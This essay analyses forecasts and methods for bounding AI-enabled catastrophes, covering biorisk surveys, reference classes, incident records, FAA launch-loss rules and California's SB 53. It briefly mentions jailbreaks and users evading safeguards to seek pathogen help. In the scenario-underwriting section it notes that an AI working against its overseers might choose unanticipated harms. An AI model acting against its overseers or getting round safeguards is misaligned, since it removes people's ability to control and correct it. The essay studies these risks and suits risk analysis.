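In 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of such an epidemic in 2028. Their answers appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
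| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards include blocking "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around an AI's refusals) and legally requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts expected these measures to remove about 90% of the added risk.

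Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecast should then have risen from 0.3% to 1.5%. However, someone who expects a milestone in the 2030s probably imagines that AI will be better at everything else by then too. If AI reaches the milestone years early, they may decide that the test was a poor measure of danger.

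A later survey suggests the same. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about 2028. The median forecast was still 0.3%, although AI had already passed the virology test and the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The two surveys had different participants, so the comparison is only suggestive.

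The same people also predicted the result of a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus commonly used in research. Half had only the internet, and the others also had AI models from summer 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The table shows the share expected to complete all three tasks.

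| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only about five people succeeded in one group and four in the other. By a rough calculation, these results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to nearly tripling it, but they are good evidence against a success rate as high as 27%. Forecasters had therefore underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory.

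Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a repeat with newer AI found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without. A fivefold gain in skill would thus roughly double the risk. Righetti's model assumes a closer link, in which an elevenfold rise in the number of capable people makes an epidemic seven times as likely.

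Forecasters disagreed widely around these medians. In the first round, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Parry and colleagues found a much narrower range in the second round, but by then participants had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial results, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

### Reference classes for AI catastrophe

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looked for base rates that might apply to superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. The table gives the implied chance that such AI would cause human extinction within 50 years.

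| Reference class | What goes into it | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more intelligent species | Share of other species driven extinct, such as large animals after humans arrived | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Past inventions that might have ended humanity, none of which did | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Defective products | Recalls of cars, drugs and meat | 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
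| AI systems so far | Critical incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0–0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, supernovas, bioterrorism and others | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

The average for the top row is more than 1,200 times that for the bottom row. Someone who thinks of AGI as a rival species will therefore be far more worried than someone who thinks of it as one more alleged threat, even if both calculate correctly.

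The estimate also depends on how cases are counted within a reference class. For inventions, the data contain no catastrophes, and Freitas-Groff uses the Jeffreys prior to turn that record into a probability. The low figure of 0.6% corresponds to 81 separate inventions, and the high figure of 6.3% to about seven. This tenfold difference apparently arises because the second count groups similar inventions together.

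Critics call this sort of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep responding with a class that suits its view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of results still suggests a reasonable range, and that the exercise shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. The last point is the most persuasive. The spread is less informative, because it depends on which classes the analyst thought of and how they are weighted. Combining the classes in different ways gives averages from 0.03% to 4%.

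Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough, and some of the arithmetic needs correcting. The geometric mean for the class of AI systems so far is given as 0.139%, which is impossible because the highest value in the class is 0.104%. A larger limitation for estimating severity is that the probabilities are only for extinction, not for disasters that kill a thousand or a million people.

### Forecasts by severity

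Around the beginning of 2025, traders on Manifold, a prediction market, gave a 55% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 1,000 people before 2029, and a 56% chance that one would kill at least 10,000. The second probability should not be higher than the first, because any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000. The inconsistency is small, and each question had fewer than 15 traders.

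Most forecasts are harder to compare because they define the event differently. In October 2024, the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that AI would cause more than a million deaths in any one of the next ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the views of a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) survey of 272 experts, and NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* gives the survey's highest figures. The table also includes forecasts from two public platforms, Manifold and Metaculus, from late 2024 or early 2025.

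| Forecasters | Harm caused by AI | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | One event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 62% |
| Metaculus | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, from a malfunction | Before 2032 | 25% |
| Manifold | 1 million deaths or $100 billion, including misuse | Before 2030 | 32% |
| MIT survey | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities alone | 2025–2030 | 21.5% |
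| Samotsvety | Over 1 million deaths in one year | Within ten years | 10% |
| Expert panel | Deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2050 | 2% |

Manifold's forecast of 32% for a million deaths and Metaculus's 25% for a thousand deaths could both be right, although they look inconsistent. The Manifold question includes deliberate misuse and has a lower threshold for financial damage.

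The MIT figure is harder to reconcile with the expert panel's. The panel gave a one-in-four chance of a major harm event by 2031, apparently assuming that one happens by 2050. That implies an overall chance of about 16% that AI-driven events of any kind cause 50 deaths or $100 billion in harm by 2031. The MIT experts gave a higher chance, 21.5%, even though their question set a higher death toll, covered a single category of risk and ended a year earlier. "Comparable harm" in the MIT question may cover things the panel's question left out, and the MIT figures are averages, whereas the panel's are medians.

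The format of the MIT survey may also have affected its results. MIT FutureTech, which ran the survey, says experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no firm opinion might give each level about 20 points, implying a 20% chance of catastrophe. In the fault-tree experiments, people likewise gave a cause more weight when a diagram split it into two branches.

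Dollar thresholds make the death tolls in these questions misleading. In its newer forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute equates 100,000 deaths with $220 billion. At that rate, $100 billion corresponds to about 45,000 deaths, far above the panel's threshold of 50 and far below MIT's threshold of a million. A forecast of "a million deaths or $100 billion" could therefore mostly reflect the chance of expensive cyberattacks.

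Samotsvety's question counts only deaths, but its 10% is still surprisingly high compared with the panel's figures, which imply about a 31% chance of the smaller event by 2035. Together, the two forecasts would mean that about a third of AI disasters that kill at least 50 people kill a million or more. If death tolls from AI disasters had a tail like that of epidemics, with α at about 0.7, the share would be closer to one in 1,000.

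One Samotsvety forecaster explained how the group's estimate could be as high as 10%. The forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years. They put the chance of a million deaths, counting wars fought with AI, at 70% if superintelligence arrived and 20% if it didn't, which gives a total of 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%. On this view, the worst disasters would be different in kind from today's accidents, so a curve fitted to those accidents would miss them. But other members of the group gave 1% and 2%, and the group's figure is a compromise between six very different answers.

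The panel gave a median probability of 1% to the deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progresses slowly, and 5% if it progresses rapidly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that four leading AI models gave such a catastrophe a median probability of 6% by 2050, three times the human experts' 2%. One AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark two months earlier, which is a modest reason to take the 6% seriously.

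### The record of actual harm

A base rate drawn from incident databases depends on what counts as AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, includes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people after an automated control system repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. If that system counts as AI, an event like the panel's 50-death disaster has already happened. But engineers wrote the system's rules by hand, and excluding it for that reason would remove one of the deadliest entries. Incident databases also miss harms that nobody reported or traced to AI, and a rising count may partly reflect more press coverage.

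Financial losses are easier to count, but harder to attribute to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute cites FBI figures of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. This total includes crimes committed with and without AI. It also combines many separate crimes, so it is weak evidence about the chance of a single $100 billion attack.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reported in February 2026 that no AI-enabled biological attack had happened. ChatGPT was then just over three years old, and three years without an attack are consistent with a yearly chance as high as 63%. But *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude models for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Such cases are evidence about the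 frequency of attacks but not their severity.

Even a complete list of small accidents would leave the frequency of large ones uncertain. If AI accidents followed a power law with the exponent of 0.7 found for epidemics, one with a million deaths would be about 630 times rarer than one with 100. With the exponent of 1.4 found for terrorist attacks, it would be about 400,000 times rarer. There have been too few large AI accidents to tell which exponent fits better, or whether a power law applies at all. Freitas-Groff tried several curves to extrapolate from critical AI incidents to the death of everyone alive, and called the result "tenuous".

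### Whether governments should use these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), they argue that a forecaster could try to justify such a number to a sceptic by induction, deduction or personal judgement, but that all three fail.

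Induction requires past cases that resemble the one being predicted. Car insurers have such cases, so choosing a different set of drivers might change their estimates by only 20%. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor reject comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, because neither is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The 1,200-fold gap between the estimates from Freitas-Groff's reference classes supports their argument.

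Deducing the risk of a catastrophe requires a reliable theory. Astronomers have one for asteroids. They can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and use physics and nuclear test data to estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin global agriculture. AI risk depends on technology and government, and no comparable theory exists for either.

That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Surveys show wide disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares AI models' estimates with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90% of the researchers' estimates ran from 0% to 70%, while the middle 90% of the models' estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models' closer agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because they learned from much of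 the same text.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show whose judgement to trust on rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two differ on only one question in 100. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scored better. They conclude that a habit of overestimating rare risks is impossible to detect.

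That conclusion is too strong, because most questions in their example are about ordinary events. A test could use only rare events. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, the forecasts are probably too high, since there would be only a 5% chance of this if they were right. But the same test of 0.01% forecasts would need about 30,000 questions, and accuracy on those questions might not carry over to AI.

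Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasts of AI extinction are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field and because some scoring rules set no limit on the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens. They would trust superforecasters over AI experts if they had to choose. However, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts had. Still, faster progress doesn't necessarily mean more deaths, and superforecasters came closest in the laboratory trial.

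Their argument is weaker for smaller disasters than for extinction. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people has precedents among natural pandemics, and researchers can study laboratory accidents and measure how much AI adds to a beginner's skill. Righetti gives a value for each step, so a sceptic can challenge each one separately. Evidence can also change people's minds. More than half of the forecasters who saw the trial results revised their estimates, whereas few did so in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

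A reader of the essay also objected that uncertainty about the risk weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of that. They favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, which is a defensible political principle but not evidence that the risk is low.

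A second reader noted that governments need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which they can't learn from a single probability of doom. In the biorisk study, the experts' risk estimates fell from 1.25% to 0.4% when they assumed safeguards. If they had overestimated both figures tenfold, the safeguards would still remove about two-thirds of the risk. That proportion may therefore be more reliable than either probability, but it is also based on judgement and nobody has tested it.

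## Can these methods responsibly put an upper bound on an AI-enabled incident?

For a single, well-defined incident, an analyst can responsibly give a level of harm that will probably not be exceeded, if they state that probability and allow for the chance that their model is wrong. No current method can do this for AI-enabled incidents in general, except with limits too high to be useful, such as the world's population. Judging whether an incident could cross a fixed threshold is much easier, and California's legal definition of catastrophic risk requires only that judgment.

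### Three kinds of bound

"Upper bound" can mean a ceiling set by exposure or physics, a quantile (a level that the harm exceeds only with a stated probability), or the worst scenario anyone has written down. If an attacker used AI to break into the invented dam's control software and release the water, each meaning would give a different bound on the death toll.

| Bound | Deaths | Evidence needed | How it could fail |
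|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 10,000, everyone in the flood zone | A flood map and a count of residents | The attacker opens several dams at once |
| Quantile | 1,500, with a 5% chance of more | A distribution that is accurate in its tail | The distribution describes accidents, but an attacker can choose the worst hour |
| Worst scenario | 2,000, a full breach at night | A complete list of scenarios | Nobody thought of an attacker who also disables the sirens |

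The ceiling for a single flood is the most reliable of the three, because a flood can't drown more people than it reaches. But an AI that can break into one dam's software may be able to do the same at every dam that runs it, so the ceiling has to include the people below all of them. In England and Wales, that could be as many as 2.6 million people. For a virus that spreads from person to person, the ceiling is the world's entire population.

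A limit based on physics also depends on the model used to calculate it. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the bomb's designers predicted a yield of 4–8 megatons. They had left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and killed one of the boat's crew.

Insurers and planners usually need a quantile, because guarding against the worst possible case would cost too much. However, a quantile does not show how bad the cases beyond it could be. Righetti's range for an epidemic started by a lone attacker ends at 10 million deaths, which leaves roughly a one in 20 chance of a higher toll, and that toll could be 11 million or a billion. The range also rests on judgement, which calibration tests can hardly check for such extreme outcomes.

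An upper bound based on a worst-case scenario can be too low or too high. The worst accident in the American nuclear study of 1957 was soon too low a bound because reactors had grown. The hybrid tornado in the Chicago study may be too high a bound because such a tornado may be impossible. Scenarios for AI go out of date faster than those for reactors did, because a new model can have abilities that were ruled out a few months earlier.

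### How low a risk estimate can go

Suppose a model puts the yearly chance of an AI-enabled attack that kills over 1,000 people at one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a figure like this is only the chance of the disaster *if the argument behind it is sound*. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

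P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is wrong, and a 1 in 100 chance of the attack if it is. Then:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

That is about 11 in a million, of which one comes from the modelled risk and ten from the possibility that the model is wrong. A better simulation that lowered the modelled risk to one in a billion would still leave a total of about ten in a million. To get below that, the analyst has to reduce the chance of a flaw or show that a flaw would matter less.

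Serious flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also describe a safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven, New York. Physicists calculated a chance of less than two in a billion per year that the collider would create a form of matter able to consume the Earth. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

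The collider had been running for five years when two researchers found that the argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for observer selection. The corrected limit was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. This flaw was harmless, which shows why the chance of disaster *given* a flaw is so important. In the example above, if that chance were one in a million instead of 1 in 100, the total would stay at about one in a million.

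Ord and colleagues call this the hardest term to estimate. It is roughly the risk a person would assume if they had no model, so people who already disagree about the dangers of AI will also disagree about how much a model's low estimate should reassure them.

A flawed model that puts a risk at 10% or 30% could just as easily have overestimated it as underestimated it, but when the modelled risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a more extreme case. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that it would cause a black-hole disaster, but nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

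The published analysis was more careful. It gave no probability and relied on three arguments. Black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar ones that stopped inside the Earth. If that argument also failed, the survival of very dense stars would show that any black hole must grow too slowly to threaten the Earth. Using several separate arguments reduces the chance that all of them are wrong, though Ord and colleagues still thought the collider needed further review.

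A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw would be very optimistic for a model of AI risk. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, two groups of estimators could differ more than tenfold on the harm that AI adds. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10, and the chance of an attack given a flaw is still 1 in 100, the total probability of an attack is at least 1 in 1,000, whatever the model's estimate.

### Maximum probable loss

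The US Federal Aviation Administration has long set a bound for a kind of disaster that has never happened, a commercial rocket launch that kills many bystanders. Before each launch, the company must show that it can cover the "maximum probable loss", usually by buying insurance. The federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 440.3 Definitions*, defines this as the greatest loss that one can reasonably expect. A loss to bystanders counts as reasonably expected if its probability is at least 1 in 10 million, and a loss to government property if its probability is at least 1 in 100,000. The maximum probable loss is therefore a quantile, and larger losses remain possible.

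The FAA (2021) describes two ways of calculating it. The old method, from the early 1990s, was a parameter chain for a single accident. Analysts multiplied the area hit by debris by the population density to get the number of people killed or seriously injured, then added casualties from fires and collapsing buildings. They valued each casualty at $3 million and added half that amount for property damage. Twenty casualties would give $60 million plus $30 million, or $90 million.

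In 2015 or 2016 (official accounts differ), the FAA switched to simulating thousands of accidents for each launch. A program calculates where each fragment lands and whom it hits, then combines the results into a risk curve like Kaplan and Garrick's. The analyst then finds the number of casualties that the launch has only a 1 in 10 million chance of exceeding and converts it to dollars.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had criticised the old method. GAO's *Commercial Space Launches* (2012) noted that the FAA used a single loss scenario, had never asked outside experts to review it, and had kept the $3 million figure since 1988. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2017) reported that the estimated number of casualties had probably been too high and the cost of each one too low. These errors partly cancel, so correcting only the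 number of casualties makes the total too low. The FAA corrected that number, but in January 2025 it was still deciding whether to change the cost per casualty.

The cut-off of 1 in 10 million is also a problem. It determines how much of the risk falls on taxpayers, but GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) found that the FAA had changed its method without re-examining it. In FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), a committee drawn largely from industry recommended a cut-off of 1 in 1 million and no change to the $3 million. Launch companies have an interest in both recommendations, which would keep insurance costs down. The committee also complained that the FAA had refused it full access to reports on the modelling software. That complaint is fair regardless of the committee's interests, because outsiders need to examine a model to find its errors.

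Experience can't confirm the bound either. By the rule of three, it would take 30 million launches without a larger loss to show that the chance of one is below 1 in 10 million. When GAO first reviewed the method, American companies had never made more than 17 licensed launches in a year. The flawed-argument formula also applies. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulation is badly wrong, and in that case a 1 in 10,000 chance that losses exceed the insured amount, the real risk is double the official one.

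The maximum probable loss is still useful, even though worse outcomes are possible, because the law specifies who pays if a loss exceeds it. The government covers claims above the insured amount, up to about $3.1 billion in 2017, if Congress approves the money. Beyond that, the company is responsible again.

AI-enabled attacks have no such arrangement, and they are also harder to simulate. Debris from a failing rocket falls onto a mapped population according to well-known physics, but an attacker chooses the target and may look for one that the model left out.

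### What current rules ask for

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). According to a California Assembly bill analysis, the harm must come from a single incident. Examples include help with biological weapons, and cyberattacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

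Some summaries, including Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*, mention only deaths. A chemical attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 60 would meet the threshold, but a parameter chain that counted only deaths would miss it. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the definition also excludes risks from publicly accessible information and harm to which the AI model did not materially contribute.

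Large developers must publish a plan for identifying, assessing and reducing these risks and, according to ZwillGen (2025), report their risk assessments to the state. Neither duty requires them to estimate the maximum toll. The threshold looks like a political choice rather than the result of a model. An earlier version of the bill set it at 100 people, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

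Judging whether an incident could pass a threshold takes much less precision than estimating its maximum severity. Both sides in the Chicago tornado dispute would have agreed that such a tornado could kill more than 50 people, since even the critics' lowest fatality rate gives hundreds of deaths. At the invented dam, a fatality rate of just over 0.5% would be enough to exceed 50 deaths. Estimates can also show that an incident falls below a threshold. Even with AI that saturates both of SaferAI's benchmarks, one successful ransomware attack on a small company costs about $950,000, roughly a thousandth of the law's $1 billion threshold.

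Even when the size of a potential incident is clear, developers must judge whether it is likely enough to be a "foreseeable and material" risk, and SB 53 gives no number for this. They must also judge whether AI would materially contribute. In Righetti's main scenario, an epidemic would kill millions with or without AI, so the death toll doesn't help answer that question. And because 51 deaths and 5 million both exceed the threshold, exceeding it can show that a developer needs safeguards but not how much to spend on them.

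The European Union's rules are less specific about method. Under Measure 3.3 of the Code of Practice for the EU AI Act, providers of the most advanced models carry out "state of the art" risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define the phrase. Two companies could therefore model the same risk in incompatible ways and both say they had followed the code.

### Pairing scenario writers with underwriters

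*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make lists of scenarios more complete. One team writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely the story is and how much the catastrophe would cost. An agency adds the result to a running total, publishes it, and starts another round.

The model for this is an exercise in the US government's terrorism insurance programme. Insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The bomb contained 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and the wind was from the southwest. With that much detail, an insurer can look up which buildings and workers it covers in the affected area.

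The Atlanta exercise involved estimating losses but not a probability, so it is a precedent for only half of the proposal. The details that help in estimating the loss also make the probability hard to use, because the chance of that exact bomb at that corner and hour is practically zero. A planner needs the chance of any similar bomb, and the underwriters would have to decide what counts as similar.

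Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the two groups separate so that underwriters can treat a frightening story sceptically and give it a very low probability. This is sensible because someone who has spent weeks making a catastrophe plausible is a poor judge of how plausible it is. The process could then correct exaggerated fears as well as complacency.

They also use a mathematical model to show how much expected loss an analyst overlooks by not speculating. Suppose underwriters give a scenario a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and a cost of $20 billion, which is an expected loss of $20 million a year. An analyst with a 30% chance of thinking of that scenario unaided would miss $14 million a year on average. The missed amounts add up across scenarios.

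This result assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that without a real catastrophe there is no "reality check" on the estimates. If underwriters consistently overestimate strange risks tenfold, each new scenario adds to the error. Writers could also inflate the total by splitting one danger into several scenarios.

Even if the process works, it can't produce an upper bound, because there will still be catastrophes nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that analysts who have imagined many catastrophes may underestimate the rest. They also note that malicious people could learn from the scenarios, and that an AI working against its overseers might prefer a kind of harm the overseers had not thought of. Keeping some scenarios secret would reduce both dangers but make the estimates harder to check.

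Nobody has yet tried the full procedure for AI. A trial could at least measure how incomplete the lists are. If two teams each wrote 20 scenarios independently and only two appeared on both lists, a standard method for estimating animal populations would give an estimate of about 200 scenarios in all (20 × 20 ÷ 2). The true number would probably be higher, because both teams would tend to think of the same obvious scenarios. The trial would be cheap, and a small overlap would be a good reason not to call the worst scenario on either list a maximum.

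### When to publish an uncertain bound

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when a choice is unavoidable, decision-makers have to use expert probabilities, even rough and disputed ones, because doing nothing is also a choice. The FAA has to require some amount of insurance, and California had to set its threshold at some level. An official who refuses to estimate a risk still acts on a guess about it, but others can't check that guess if it stays private.

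Narayanan and Kapoor object that such numbers look like measurements but are only opinions. People also repeat the numbers without the assumptions behind them. A reader who sees only "13,000 to 45,000" for Chicago can't tell that both ends depend on an assumed fatality rate. A high figure may overwhelm planners, as the 2008 critics feared, and a low one may lead them to think they can ignore the risk.

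These objections are convincing when only a maximum is published, but much weaker when the chain of parameters behind it is published too. Critics could challenge the 10% fatality rate because Wurman and colleagues had published it. If Wurman and colleagues had announced only a death toll, critics could only have offered a competing opinion. Publishing an uncertain bound is therefore reasonable, but only under conditions that address the ways such bounds fail.

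An upper bound should be stated with the event it covers, the probability of exceeding it and the assumptions behind it. "At most 10 million deaths" is misleading because it leaves these out. A more responsible version would be "If a lone attacker starts an epidemic, we think there is a 5% chance that it kills more than 10 million people", which others can dispute. For AI, the assumptions include which model the attacker has and which safeguards are in place, and the estimate should no longer be used once either changes.

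Analysts should also include the chance that their model is wrong, and should not claim a probability lower than that chance justifies. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculation, comparing it with independent models, and appointing a team to argue that the danger is real. They also suggest checking that the model correctly predicts smaller, more common disasters. For example, analysts should not use a cyber-risk model to set the limit for a national blackout if it can't match ordinary ransomware losses.

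Finally, whoever uses the bound needs a plan for an incident that exceeds it. A hospital that reserves beds for the 95th percentile should know where it would send additional patients, just as the launch rules specify who pays above the insured amount. The exact bound hardly matters if a safeguard is worth buying whether an attack would kill 200 people or 20,000. But if the decision changes within that range, the official should say which toll they assumed and why, since the model alone doesn't determine which one to use.
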